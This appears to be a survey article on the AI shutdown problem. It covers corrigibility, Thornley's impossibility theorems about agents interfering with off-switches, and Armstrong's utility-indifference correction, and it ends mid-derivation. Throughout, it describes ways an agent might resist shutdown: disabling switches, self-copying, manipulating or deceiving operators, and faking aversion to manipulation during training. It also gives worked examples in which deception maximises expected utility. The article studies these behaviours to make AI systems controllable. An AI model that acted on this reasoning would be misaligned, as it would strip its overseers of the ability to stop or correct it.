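# The shutdown problem: impossibility theorems and the preference conditions that avoid them

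## What the shutdown problem is and how preferences are described

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down on command, does not try to prevent or cause the command, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It draws on computer science and decision theory, the study of how agents choose, and should choose, when outcomes are uncertain. Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one at the University of Oxford formalized the problem in 2015. Much of the work since then consists of proofs about what preferences an agent must have for it not to interfere with its off-switch.

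The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes one such agent, which he names Robot. In Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, Robot knows that people can switch it off, has some goal, and is able to disable its own off-switch. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has no such power, so whether MuZero stops depends only on what its operators want. Whether Robot stops depends also on what Robot wants. ("Wants" is shorthand. It is enough that Robot acts as if it wanted something, in the way that MuZero acts as if it wanted to checkmate its opponent.)

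Suppose that Robot's goal is to discover facts. If its operators switch it off at noon, it discovers nothing in the afternoon, so disabling the switch in the morning serves the goal. The same reasoning applies to making paperclips or proving theorems, and it doesn't assume that Robot values its own existence. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A capable agent could also resist shutdown without touching the switch, by copying itself to another server, blocking access to its power source, or talking its operators out of using the switch.

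Researchers disagree about how widely this reasoning applies. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) hold that it applies to almost any goal that could be written as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The philosopher David Thorstad is less sure. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an agent may have many goals, and respect for human preferences may be among them, so showing that staying switched on helps with one goal does not show that it helps with the whole set. His point matters for predicting how often agents will resist shutdown, but it does not help a designer who cannot check which goals an agent has picked up. Some resistance already occurs, at low rates. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models shutdown requests during programming and other computer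 tasks, and none complied in every scenario.

### Corrigibility and the narrower problem

The 2015 paper is about a wider property than willingness to shut down. Soares and colleagues count an agent as corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off; if it does not manipulate or deceive them; if it tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage; and if it preserves the programmers' power to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents. They then take the shutdown button as a small model in which to study all this, on the ground that shutting a system down is a crude form of correction. The agent in the model maximises the expected value of a utility function U, and they ask five things of U:

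1. U must give the agent a reason to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U must not give it a reason to prevent the pressing.
3. U must not give it a reason to press the button itself, or to bring the pressing about in some other way.
4. U must give it a reason to build sub-agents and successors only so far as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent should maximise a second function, U_N, which is the programmers' first and possibly mistaken attempt to write down their own goals.

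The third demand is needed even though an agent eager to shut down sounds harmless. Programmers press the button when they see alarming behaviour, so an agent that expects to gain from a press, and cannot reach the button itself, has a reason to behave alarmingly.

Thornley uses the three demands in the opening definition. His second combines the second and third on the list, his third is a looser form of the fifth, and he omits the explicit demand about successors. He calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when we want it to. This is the narrower property, because a shutdownable agent could still refuse to let anyone modify it or fail to repair a broken button. Thornley also drops the assumption that the agent maximises a utility function, which lets him ask which other kinds of preferences would work.

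Other definitions exist. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, and they define a formal variant called "shutdown instructability". Thorstad replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and restricts the problem to specified circumstances. Thorstad also removes the ban on causing the request, because an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. The theorems concern the versions given by Thornley and by Soares and colleagues.

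### Why the agent must also be useful

The problem is hard because the agent must also be competent. A machine that does nothing, or that shuts down a moment after starting, will not interfere with its shutdown button, but nobody would build it in place of a machine that works. Thornley argues that if the only shutdownable agents are useless, developers may choose useful agents that are not shutdownable. He argues from his theorems that two of the qualities that make an agent useful, the ability to make fine distinctions between better and worse outcomes and the willingness to wait for better ones, also give it reasons to interfere with the button.

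A more direct plan would be to train agents that always do what people want, or that are reliably averse to resisting shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) treats these as good first and second lines of defence but doubts that developers can count on either, because both depend on complicated facts about human preferences. For example, an agent that delays its shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that delays it by satisfying its user is not, and no simple formula separates the two cases. Thornley therefore looks for conditions simple enough that developers can train agents to satisfy them with some confidence.

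### Trajectories and lotteries

In these models, the environment is in some state at each timestep, and the agent takes an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the possible next states. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions up to shutdown, and can be thought of as a possible life of the agent. Its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ represents a trajectory of length 2 in which an agent discovers six facts at the first timestep and two at the second, then shuts down at the third.

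The agent seldom knows which trajectory an action will lead to, so it chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. For example, Robot might assign probability 0.3 to ⟨6, shutdown⟩ and 0.7 to ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ if it leaves its switch alone. The notation pX + (1 − p)Y stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise, and a single trajectory counts as a lottery with probability 1. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, it also prefers the action it believes will give the first to the action it believes will give the second. This is how its preferences about whole trajectories determine what it does with a shutdown button.

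### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley starts from weak preference. To weakly prefer X to Y is, roughly, to find X at least as good as Y. The other preference relations are defined by whether an agent weakly prefers X to Y and whether it weakly prefers Y to X.

| Weakly prefers X to Y | Weakly prefers Y to X | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strictly prefers X to Y |
| no | yes | strictly prefers Y to X |
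| yes | yes | indifferent between X and Y |
| no | no | has a preferential gap between X and Y |

"Prefers" without an adverb means "strictly prefers", so the last two rows both describe ways of lacking a preference. Someone who may take either of two identical ten-dollar notes is indifferent between them, and adding a single coin to one note would make them prefer it. Someone with a preferential gap between two options may still lack a preference after one of them is improved in this way.

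Thornley illustrates the gap with ice cream. Let X be pistachio, Y mint, and Y⁺ the same mint with chocolate chips. A customer may prefer mint with chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either of them.

No single real-valued utility function can represent this customer's preferences. Suppose that u gives each flavour a number, and that the customer prefers one flavour to another exactly when its number is higher. The customer has no preference between X and Y, so neither number is higher and u(X) = u(Y). The customer also has no preference between X and Y⁺, so u(X) = u(Y⁺). Then u(Y) = u(Y⁺), but the customer prefers Y⁺ to Y, which requires u(Y⁺) > u(Y).

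The contradiction comes from giving each flavour a single score. If each flavour instead has two scores, say for richness and freshness, the customer can prefer one flavour to another exactly when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. With pistachio at (3, 1), mint at (1, 2) and mint with chips at (1, 3), the customer prefers mint with chips to mint but has no preference between pistachio and either of them, and this pattern is consistent.

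The customer's gap is limited, since Thornley concedes that adding raisins to the mint would make the customer prefer the pistachio. Such preferences are locally incomplete. The agents Thornley proposes to build have a gap between every two trajectories of different length, and no improvement to either one, however large, creates a preference. He calls this global incompleteness. He sees no reason why a gap should have a maximum size, but the ice cream example is evidence only for local incompleteness.

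### Preference as a pattern of choice

Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so the term can apply to a machine even though it is doubtful whether machines have a psychology. An agent prefers X to Y if it would deterministically choose X over Y whenever it had just those two options. It lacks a preference if it would choose between them stochastically, sometimes taking one and sometimes the other. A customer who takes pistachio on some days and mint on others lacks a preference between the two, but if he takes mint with chips over plain mint every time, he prefers mint with chips.

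An observer needs repeated choices to tell a preference from the lack of one. To tell indifference from a preferential gap, the observer must also improve or worsen one option and watch the agent choose again. One odd result of this behavioural definition is that an agent that always takes the left-hand of two identical cups counts as preferring it, whatever causes the habit. Other writers hold that an agent without a preference sticks with whatever it already has, but Thornley objects that some sets of options contain no obvious status quo. The behavioural definition has a large advantage for his purpose, because operators trying to shut an agent down care about its behaviour.

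It also makes the ice cream trio hard to deny, since anyone can choose that way. But the trio may not show a gap, because one could insist that the customer is indifferent both times and accept that indifference does not carry over from one pair to the next. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the arguments need not show any obstacle to rational choice.

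### Four standard conditions

Transitivity requires that an agent that weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z. The usual argument for it is that someone whose preferences run in a circle can lose money by trading according to them. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), an academic prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. He pays a dean twenty dollars for each of three swaps and ends up with the contract he started with, sixty dollars poorer.

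Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. It rules out only preferential gaps. The ice cream customer can satisfy transitivity and still violate completeness.

Independence requires that an agent's preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. For example, an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z. The rationale is that Z is equally likely either way, so it gives the agent no reason to change its preference.

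Expected utility theory describes an agent that gives each outcome a number, its utility, weights the utilities by the outcomes' probabilities and prefers the lottery with the higher total. If Robot's utility is the number of facts discovered, the lottery described earlier is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4. Gustafsson notes that, for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, the theory follows from transitivity, completeness, a strong form of independence and continuity. Continuity roughly excludes outcomes so good or so bad that no probability of them, however small, could be outweighed.

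### How to read an impossibility theorem

Each theorem about shutdown shows that any agent satisfying certain conditions will, in certain situations, interfere with its shutdown button. Each condition looks innocent on its own, and some seem to be part of being sensible. It follows that an agent that never interferes in those situations must break at least one condition. Thornley concludes that we can be no more confident that an agent will leave the button alone than that it breaks at least one of the conditions. Giving up any one of them is therefore a possible way to avoid the problem.

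The conditions are only candidates for violation, because violating one does not by itself make an agent safe. For each condition, Thornley asks whether developers could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help to keep the agent shutdownable. For example, one of his conditions is that the agent thinks at least one timestep ahead. An agent that violates this condition may well leave its shutdown button alone, but it is hard to see how it would be useful. On a first pass through his conditions, Thornley finds none for which both answers are clearly yes.

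Researchers have nonetheless proposed several solutions. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2015 paper, proposed adding a correcting term to the utility function, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. A second approach leaves the agent uncertain about what its human overseer wants, which gives it a reason to defer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that when the overseer is imperfectly rational, the agent must have this uncertainty to stay under supervision. They also suggest giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it, which would mean giving up continuity. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making the agent want to be shut down, and argue that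 it need not manipulate people into doing it. Developers could instead train an aversion to tampering with the button, but Thornley thinks this can be at most part of a solution, because they could not tell whether the aversion was general or strong enough. They could also make the agent impatient, so that it places little value on a longer life, but the more impatient it is, the less useful it becomes. Thornley himself proposes giving up completeness and training agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

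## Theorems that say ordinary agents will interfere with their shutdown button

The oldest of these results concern agents that maximise expected utility. In Soares and colleagues' three-timestep model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it, and the agent sees which they did and acts again. They then try the obvious utility function, which scores outcomes by U_N, the programmers' draft of their goals, if the button is not pressed. If it is pressed, the agent gets a fixed utility, c_high, for shutting down and a lower utility for doing anything else.

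After a press this agent will shut down, because c_high is the larger payoff. But it is hard to choose how large to make c_high, because the agent weighs it against what it could get from U_N, so its size affects what the agent does before the press. If the utility function dealt only with shutdown, the size wouldn't matter, since adding a constant to every utility doesn't change an agent's preferences.

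Suppose that the agent's normal action is worth 10 if no press follows, and that the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent could instead deceive the programmers. The effort lowers the value of the no-press case to 9, but it cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. The expected utilities are:

- acting normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c_high
- deceiving the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c_high

Deception has the higher expected utility whenever c_high is below 7.75. Soares and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for any action that lowers U_N and makes a press less likely. The threshold is v − qχ/δ, where v is the value of the manipulative action when no press follows, χ is the amount by which the action lowers U_N, q is the normal chance of no press, and δ is the amount by which the action raises that chance. Here it is 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75.

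A second theorem covers the opposite mistake, setting c_high too high. Suppose another action also loses the agent one unit but raises the chance of a press to 0.9. The agent prefers this action to acting normally once c_high is above 10.25. Between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent has no reason to raise or lower the chance of a press. In this small model, the programmers can safely set c_high to 10, the most the agent could get without a press.

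If manipulation lowers the agent's utility by χ instead of 1, the safe range runs from 10 − 2.25χ to 10 + 0.25χ. The range shrinks as χ falls, so an agent that loses almost nothing by deceiving people needs a payoff that is almost exactly right. The programmers may not know the right value when they build the agent, and it will change as the agent's prospects change. For example, an agent that wins a lottery has more to lose if the button is pressed. Armstrong's correcting term is meant to keep the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed, even as its prospects change.

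These theorems compare one manipulative action with one normal action, so they show that the agent has an incentive to manipulate, not that it will. Soares and colleagues also warn that an action that makes a press less likely isn't necessarily manipulation, even if the agent gives something up to take it. For example, an agent that puts extra effort into making its sub-agents obedient may reassure the programmers, who then have less reason to press the button.

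Thornley proves three theorems that cover a much wider class of agents, including many that do not maximise expected utility. He also gives conditions under which an agent with an incentive to manipulate the button will do so. He relates the size of the problem to how discriminating and patient the agent is.

### The First Theorem: from preference to interference

Thornley begins with what he calls a shutdown-influencing state. The agent has three possible actions, Prevent, Leave and Cause, to which it assigns probabilities f, g and h of the button being pressed, with f < g < h. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down immediately; otherwise, it carries on. The actions change only the probability of a press, not what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed. An ordinary good deed that makes people less inclined to press the button falls outside this definition, because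 it changes other things too.

Let P be the lottery that the agent expects if someone presses the button, and U the lottery that it expects if nobody does. Strictly there are three of each, since a trajectory includes the agent's past actions and so records which action it took. With f = 0.1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9, the agent faces this choice:

| Action | Chance of a press | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
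| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.1 P_Prevent + 0.9 U_Prevent |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 P_Leave + 0.5 U_Leave |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.9 P_Cause + 0.1 U_Cause |

The theorem has six conditions.

1. Option Set Independence: whether the agent weakly prefers X to Y does not depend on what else it could choose.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next timestep, for each action now and each state that might follow, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives.
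3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in which actions it took in shutdown-influencing states.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one part to the other leaves it indifferent. For example, an agent indifferent between X and Y is indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.
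5. Transitivity of weak preference, as defined earlier.
6. Better Chances: for any probabilities p > q, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y.

Two of these conditions are weaker than they look. Backward Induction requires the agent to think one timestep ahead, but the agent's predictions need not be accurate, and it can care about its past actions as well as their effects. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation rules out only caring about having tried to influence the button, so the agent can still care a great deal about whether the button ends up pressed.

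Thornley proves from these conditions that if the agent prefers some U to the corresponding P, it will reliably choose Prevent, which he calls being shutdown-averse. He also proves that if it prefers some P to the corresponding U, it will reliably choose Cause, which he calls being shutdown-seeking.

In the proof for Prevent, P_Prevent, P_Leave and P_Cause assign the same probabilities to trajectories that differ only in the action taken at the button. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes the agent indifferent between those trajectories, and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries then makes it indifferent between the three lotteries. The same reasoning makes it indifferent between U_Prevent, U_Leave and U_Cause.

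Now suppose that the agent prefers U_Prevent to P_Prevent. Since it is indifferent between the different versions of U and between the different versions of P, Transitivity carries the preference across, and the agent prefers U_Leave to P_Leave. By Better Chances, it then prefers a 0.9 chance of U_Leave to a 0.5 chance:

0.9 U_Leave + 0.1 P_Leave is preferred to 0.5 U_Leave + 0.5 P_Leave.

The lottery on the right is the one that Leave gives. The one on the left differs from Prevent's only in recording the wrong action, and the agent is indifferent between those two. So it prefers Prevent to Leave. The same argument with 0.1 in place of 0.5 shows that it prefers Prevent to Cause. Backward Induction ensures that the agent treats its actions as these lotteries, and Option Set Independence ensures that a preference between two of them still holds when the third is available. Thornley assumes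 throughout that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one, so this agent always chooses Prevent. If it instead prefers P to U, the same steps with the probabilities reversed show that it always chooses Cause.

The proof does not depend on how strongly the agent prefers U or how far apart the probabilities are. If Prevent lowered the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.499, the agent would still choose it, because an agent loses nothing by tampering in a shutdown-influencing state.

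The proof depends on the strict preferences in Better Chances. Thorstad's restatement of the theorem uses a weaker condition, on which an agent that weakly prefers X to Y also weakly prefers a higher chance of X. This condition is too weak to prove the theorem. For example, an agent might rank lotteries by the best trajectory they could yield, however improbable. If U and P are single trajectories and the agent prefers U to P, it is still indifferent between the three actions in the table, because each leaves some chance of U. It may well leave the button alone. This agent satisfies the weaker condition and can satisfy the other five, but it is not shutdown-averse.

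Better Chances also applies when an agent has no preference between U and P. Given the remaining conditions, such an agent has no preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause. This does not ensure that it leaves the button alone, since an agent without a preference sometimes takes one option and sometimes another. But Thornley observes in a later account of the problem that any incentive not to manipulate the button will then decide the agent's choice. The effort required to manipulate it might be enough.

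### The Second Theorem: discriminating agents have preferences about the button

The First Theorem would be harmless if useful agents seldom preferred U to P or P to U. The Second Theorem makes this unlikely for agents with complete preferences. Its conditions are Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If an agent satisfying them lacks a preference between X and Y, it prefers any improved version of either one to the other, and it prefers either one to any worsened version of the other.

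To prove this, let X⁺ be a lottery that the agent prefers to X. By Completeness, the agent has no preferential gaps, so its lack of preference between X and Y must be indifference. It weakly prefers X⁺ to X and X to Y, so by Transitivity it weakly prefers X⁺ to Y. If it also weakly preferred Y to X⁺, then by Transitivity it would weakly prefer X to X⁺, which contradicts its strict preference for X⁺ over X. So it strictly prefers X⁺ to Y. The same reasoning proves the other three cases.

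Thornley applies this to an agent trained to discover facts. Suppose there are six short trajectories, in which it discovers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 facts, and six long ones with the same numbers. A useful agent should prefer more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length. Otherwise, nobody could rely on it to choose the action that leads to more facts.

If the agent lacks a preference between the short trajectory with 3 facts and the long trajectory with 2, it prefers every long trajectory with more than 2 facts to that short one, because each is better than the long trajectory with 2. It also prefers the short trajectory to every long trajectory with fewer than 2 facts, because each of those is worse. The same reasoning applies to the other short trajectories, so for each one there is at most one long trajectory where the agent lacks a preference between the two. There are 6 × 6 =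 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory, so the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 of them and has one in at least 30.

An agent that cares only about the number of facts has 6 ties. It prefers the long trajectory in 15 of the other pairs and the short one in the remaining 15. An agent that treats the longer life as worth two extra facts has only 4 ties. Thornley acknowledges that real agents would have less regular preferences than either, but the argument needs very little regularity. His later, simplified version requires only that the agent prefer one long trajectory to another. The agent must then have a preference between any given short trajectory and at least one of those two long ones.

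The figure of 30 does not count occasions for interference, however, because a preference between two trajectories affects what the agent does about the button only if pressing the button could determine which one occurs. Any facts the fact-finding agent discovered before the press are part of both possible futures, so if it cannot lose facts, it will never have to choose between 5 facts with shutdown now and 3 facts with shutdown later. It will choose between the facts it already has and those facts plus perhaps some more. An agent that only counts facts will therefore never prefer to be shut down. In a shutdown-influencing state, it will reliably choose Prevent whenever it expects to discover more facts. When it expects to discover none, it has no preference among the three actions and may take any of them, including Cause.

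Agents with other goals could try either to prevent shutdown or to cause it. An agent that tries to make money can also lose it, and may sometimes expect to do better by shutting down. Thornley thinks that wanting to be shut down threatens an agent's usefulness rather than its shutdownability, but he wants agents to have no incentive to cause or prevent shutdown.

### The Third Theorem: patient agents will pay

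Tampering with a shutdown button usually takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. Thornley calls these resource-preserving reasons for leaving the button alone. The Third Theorem gives grounds to doubt that they are strong enough to keep an agent from interfering if it is willing to wait for better results.

Thornley assumes that how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep can be represented by a real number, called a utility. He also assumes Pareto Indifference, under which the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utilities at each timestep and the button is pressed at the same time in both. A trajectory can then be written as a list of utilities ending in "shutdown". These assumptions do not require the agent to add up the utilities or maximise their expected total.

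A perfectly patient agent does not care about the order of the utilities. It is indifferent, for example, between ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩. The theorem needs much less than that. Let a, b and c be sequences of utilities, possibly empty, and let i and j be single utilities. Minimal Patience requires that for some choice of these, some e > 0 and some k and l, the agent ranks three trajectories in the following order, strictly preferring each one to the next:

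1. ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩
2. ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩
3. ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩

In words, there is at least one situation in which the agent would give up e now to gain ke later, and would refuse to gain e now if it meant losing le later. An agent without even this much patience would consider only the next timestep. Since every action begins a new timestep, Thornley expects that it would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

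For example, if a and b are empty, i = j = 10, e = 5 and k = l = 2, the agent prefers ⟨5, 20, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩, and ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨15, 0, shutdown⟩. Completeness leaves three possibilities for how the agent ranks ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ against ⟨10, shutdown⟩, in which a press at the second timestep cuts the trajectory short.

1. The agent prefers ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩. It also prefers ⟨5, 20, shutdown⟩ to that, so by Transitivity it prefers ⟨5, 20, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It will accept 5 less at the first timestep in a trajectory where no press comes at the second.
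2. The agent prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It prefers ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨15, 0, shutdown⟩, so it prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨15, 0, shutdown⟩. It will accept 5 less at the first timestep in a trajectory where the press comes at the second.
3. The agent is indifferent. Then both conclusions follow, since Transitivity lets a preference pass through an indifference.

The general theorem replaces these numbers with letters. Take any set of values at which an agent ranks the three trajectories in the definition of Minimal Patience in the order given there, and suppose that a press cuts the second one short, leaving ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩. The agent then prefers the first of the three to this shortened trajectory, or prefers the shortened trajectory to the third, or both. A useful agent will be patient at many sets of values, so it will have many such preferences.

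Thornley gives a further example with the fact-finding agent, whose utility at each timestep is the number of facts it discovers then. He supposes that the agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second timestep to 50 at the first. He also supposes that adding a timestep with no discoveries makes no difference to the agent, so it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. The agent therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would give up all 50 facts at the first timestep, along with the resources needed to discover them, to avoid a press at the second and discover 101 facts then.

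### What "more patient agents pay more" means

Thornley also concludes that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to prevent or cause a later press. In the theorem, k and l can be smaller for a more patient agent. If k gets smaller while the later gain ke stays the same, the earlier sacrifice e gets larger.

For example, suppose an agent discounts the future at a constant rate, so that it values a fact at the second timestep d times as much as a fact at the first. To gain 101 facts at the second timestep, it would give up as many as 50 at the first if d = 0.5, 90 if d = 0.9 and 100 if d = 1. A more patient agent will therefore give up more for the same gain.

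A more patient agent will not always give up more utility to avoid shutdown, because patience gives more weight to distant consequences, and these can favour shutdown. Suppose that staying on would bring a utility of 10 at the next timestep and −10 at the one after. An agent with d = 0.5 values this at 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so it would give up to 2.5 units of utility to avoid shutdown. An agent with d = 1 values it at 10 − 10 = 0, so it would give up nothing.

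In the first case of the proof, the agent gives up 5 and gets a future worth 20 at the next timestep instead of the original future worth 10. The theorem does not show that the agent would give up 5 merely to keep the original future. It also does not show whether a given agent gives something up to prevent a button press or to cause one.

The theorem is about which trajectories an agent prefers, and Thornley says only that these preferences suggest a willingness to spend time, energy and computing power on the button. Whether the agent interferes depends on how many resources interference would take and how likely it is to work, and the theorem covers neither. Even so, the result undermines any plan that relies only on the resources needed to interfere. The designer would need to know that tampering always takes more than the agent would spend, and a patient agent with a great deal to gain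 can be willing to spend a very large amount.

### Which conditions a designer could give up

For each condition, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would help keep the agent shutdownable.

Like Backward Induction, Better Chances fails on the first question. An agent that violated Better Chances might not prefer a high chance of success to a low one, and Thornley considers that preference part of acting even minimally sensibly under uncertainty.

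A useful agent could perhaps violate Transitivity and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, but Thornley cannot see how doing so would help, because in the First Theorem they only extend a preference between U and P to versions that differ in the record of the agent's action. Transitivity has a larger role in the Second Theorem. An agent could be described as indifferent between a short trajectory and every long one, while still preferring some long trajectories to others. It would then satisfy Completeness but violate Transitivity, and in choices between two trajectories it would behave just like an agent with preferential gaps. So whether to give up Completeness or Transitivity is partly a question of how to describe the same behaviour.

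Option Set Independence is a more promising condition to give up. Thornley notes that agents with Armstrong's correcting term would violate it. He sees some promise in that approach but also points to ways Soares and colleagues found that such agents fail to be shutdownable.

One could also keep all the conditions of the Second Theorem and build an agent with few preferences between trajectories of the same length. An agent that did not care whether it discovered 2 facts or 5 could be indifferent about its shutdown much more often, but the same lack of preference would make it bad at discovering facts.

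#### Training an aversion to tampering

Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is the natural condition to have the agent violate. A designer could train the agent to prefer trajectories in which it leaves the button alone to otherwise identical ones in which it tampers with it. Thornley calls this giving the agent terminal reasons to leave the button alone. Such an agent could also violate Pareto Indifference, since it may care whether it has tampered even when the utilities and the time of the press are the same. Thornley thinks the training is worth trying but doubts that it could give us much assurance on its own.

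The aversion might not be general enough. Developers could lower an agent's reward whenever it blocks a person's way to the button, until it reliably lets the person through. But the agent could still prevent a press in many other ways. It could hide behaviour that people would object to, talk them out of pressing with misleading arguments, make threats, recruit another agent to block the button, build a decoy, or create versions of itself that ignore the signal. Developers could train against each of these and still not know whether the agent had learned to avoid button manipulation in general or only the methods on their list.

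Thornley argues that a list is a real possibility because "button manipulation" is a complicated concept, with no simple formula for what counts. He adds that nobody understands AI systems well enough to look inside one and see which it has learned. Behavioural tests can't settle this either. Biyani and colleagues insert a shutdown request into the record of an agent's earlier work and observe whether the agent, which can check that the request is valid, stops or carries on. An agent that stops may still resist in ways the test gave it no chance to try.

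The aversion might also be too weak. An agent could leave the button alone throughout training because it never stood to gain much by tampering. Later it might find a chance to achieve its goals more fully than it ever could before, and that could outweigh the aversion. The Third Theorem adds to both worries. If a patient agent will sacrifice a good deal to avoid shutdown, it may also be willing to spend effort finding a method to which it has no aversion, or to use one it mildly dislikes.

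In the later account, Thornley describes how training could go wrong. Developers might reward manipulation that they failed to detect. They might reward the right behaviour every time and still get an agent with only a set of narrow aversions. An agent that understands its situation and already has a goal that shutdown would frustrate might also pretend to be averse to manipulation during training, to avoid being changed.

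Soares and colleagues had already objected to a similar plan to add penalties to the utility function for deception and for blocking the button. An agent that has a reason to mislead its programmers and is penalized for "deception" has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that fall outside the definition. Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to run such a search at all, even if it is expected to fail. They compare the penalties to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns the bread. They would prefer an agent that has no incentive to mislead its programmers.

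These reasons cast doubt on whether anyone could know that a trained aversion would hold, but they don't prove that it would fail. Thorstad also objects that an agent needs a special aversion only if it is already disposed to resist requests to stop. Still, a designer who wants assurance can't get it from training whose result nobody can verify.

#### Impatience and incompleteness

The Third Theorem gives developers a reason to make agents impatient, which they could do with a reward that counts for less the later it comes. But any impatience that reduces what an agent will give up to influence its button also reduces what it will give up for other later benefits. This is the trade-off between patience and shutdownability. With d = 0.1, the fact-finding agent would give up only 10 facts to avoid a press and discover 101 facts at the next timestep, but it would also take 11 facts now over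 101 at the next timestep. Thornley thinks the approach depends on whether people can ensure that tampering requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. A designer might manage that for an agent with modest abilities in a well-guarded setting. It gets harder as the agent becomes more capable, because the same interference then requires less sacrifice.

Thornley goes on to reject Completeness. Without it, the proof of the Second Theorem fails at its first step, because an agent with no preference between a short and a long trajectory may have a preferential gap instead of being indifferent. If it has a gap, improving one of the trajectories need not create a preference. The Third Theorem fails too, since a gap between ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ and ⟨10, shutdown⟩ fits none of its three cases. The First Theorem does not assume Completeness, so it still applies to an agent with gaps.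 But it predicts interference only where the agent prefers U to P or P to U, and an agent whose gaps extend from single trajectories to these lotteries has neither preference.

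## The case for making an agent indifferent to the button, and where it fails

Utility indifference keeps Completeness and gives up Option Set Independence instead. The agent is still an ordinary expected utility maximiser, but a correcting term makes it indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so it has no reason to use resources to prevent or cause a press.

The idea comes from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes an AI whose goals nobody fully understands and a guard with a finger on a detonator. To defect successfully, the AI would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Its makers could remove the incentive to do so by setting the utility of being blown up equal to the utility of defecting successfully. But if they could calculate the utility of defecting, they would do better to set it to zero.

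Armstrong's alternative requires access to the utility function u but no understanding of it. Let X be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that very probably sets off the explosives if its result is 1. Armstrong groups together the possible worlds that have the same history up to X. In each group, let U₁ be the expected value of u if X = 1, and U₀ if X = 0. The corrected function equals u in worlds where X = 0 and u − U₁ + U₀ in worlds where X = 1. Its average over the X = 1 worlds is then U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, the same as over the X = 0 worlds. Armstrong proves that an agent with this utility function makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability that X = 1. The AI may still defect, but it probably won't disarm the explosives first, because a plan without that step is simpler.

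This proposal has large advantages over training an aversion to tampering. Nobody has to define tampering, so there is no definition for the agent to find loopholes in. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) adds that the indifference would persist even in an agent much more capable than its controllers.

### The correcting term in the button model

An agent can't change the odds of a quantum measurement, but it can change the odds that someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues therefore rebuild the correction in their three-timestep model. U_N scores normal operation, as before, and U_S scores shutdown. For each first action a, let

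- q(a) be the chance of no press,
- N(a) be the expected value of U_N, given no press,
- S(a) be the expected value of U_S, given a press.

If no press comes, the agent gets U_N. If a press comes, it gets U_S + f(a), where f(a) = N(a) − S(a). The expected utility of the first action is then

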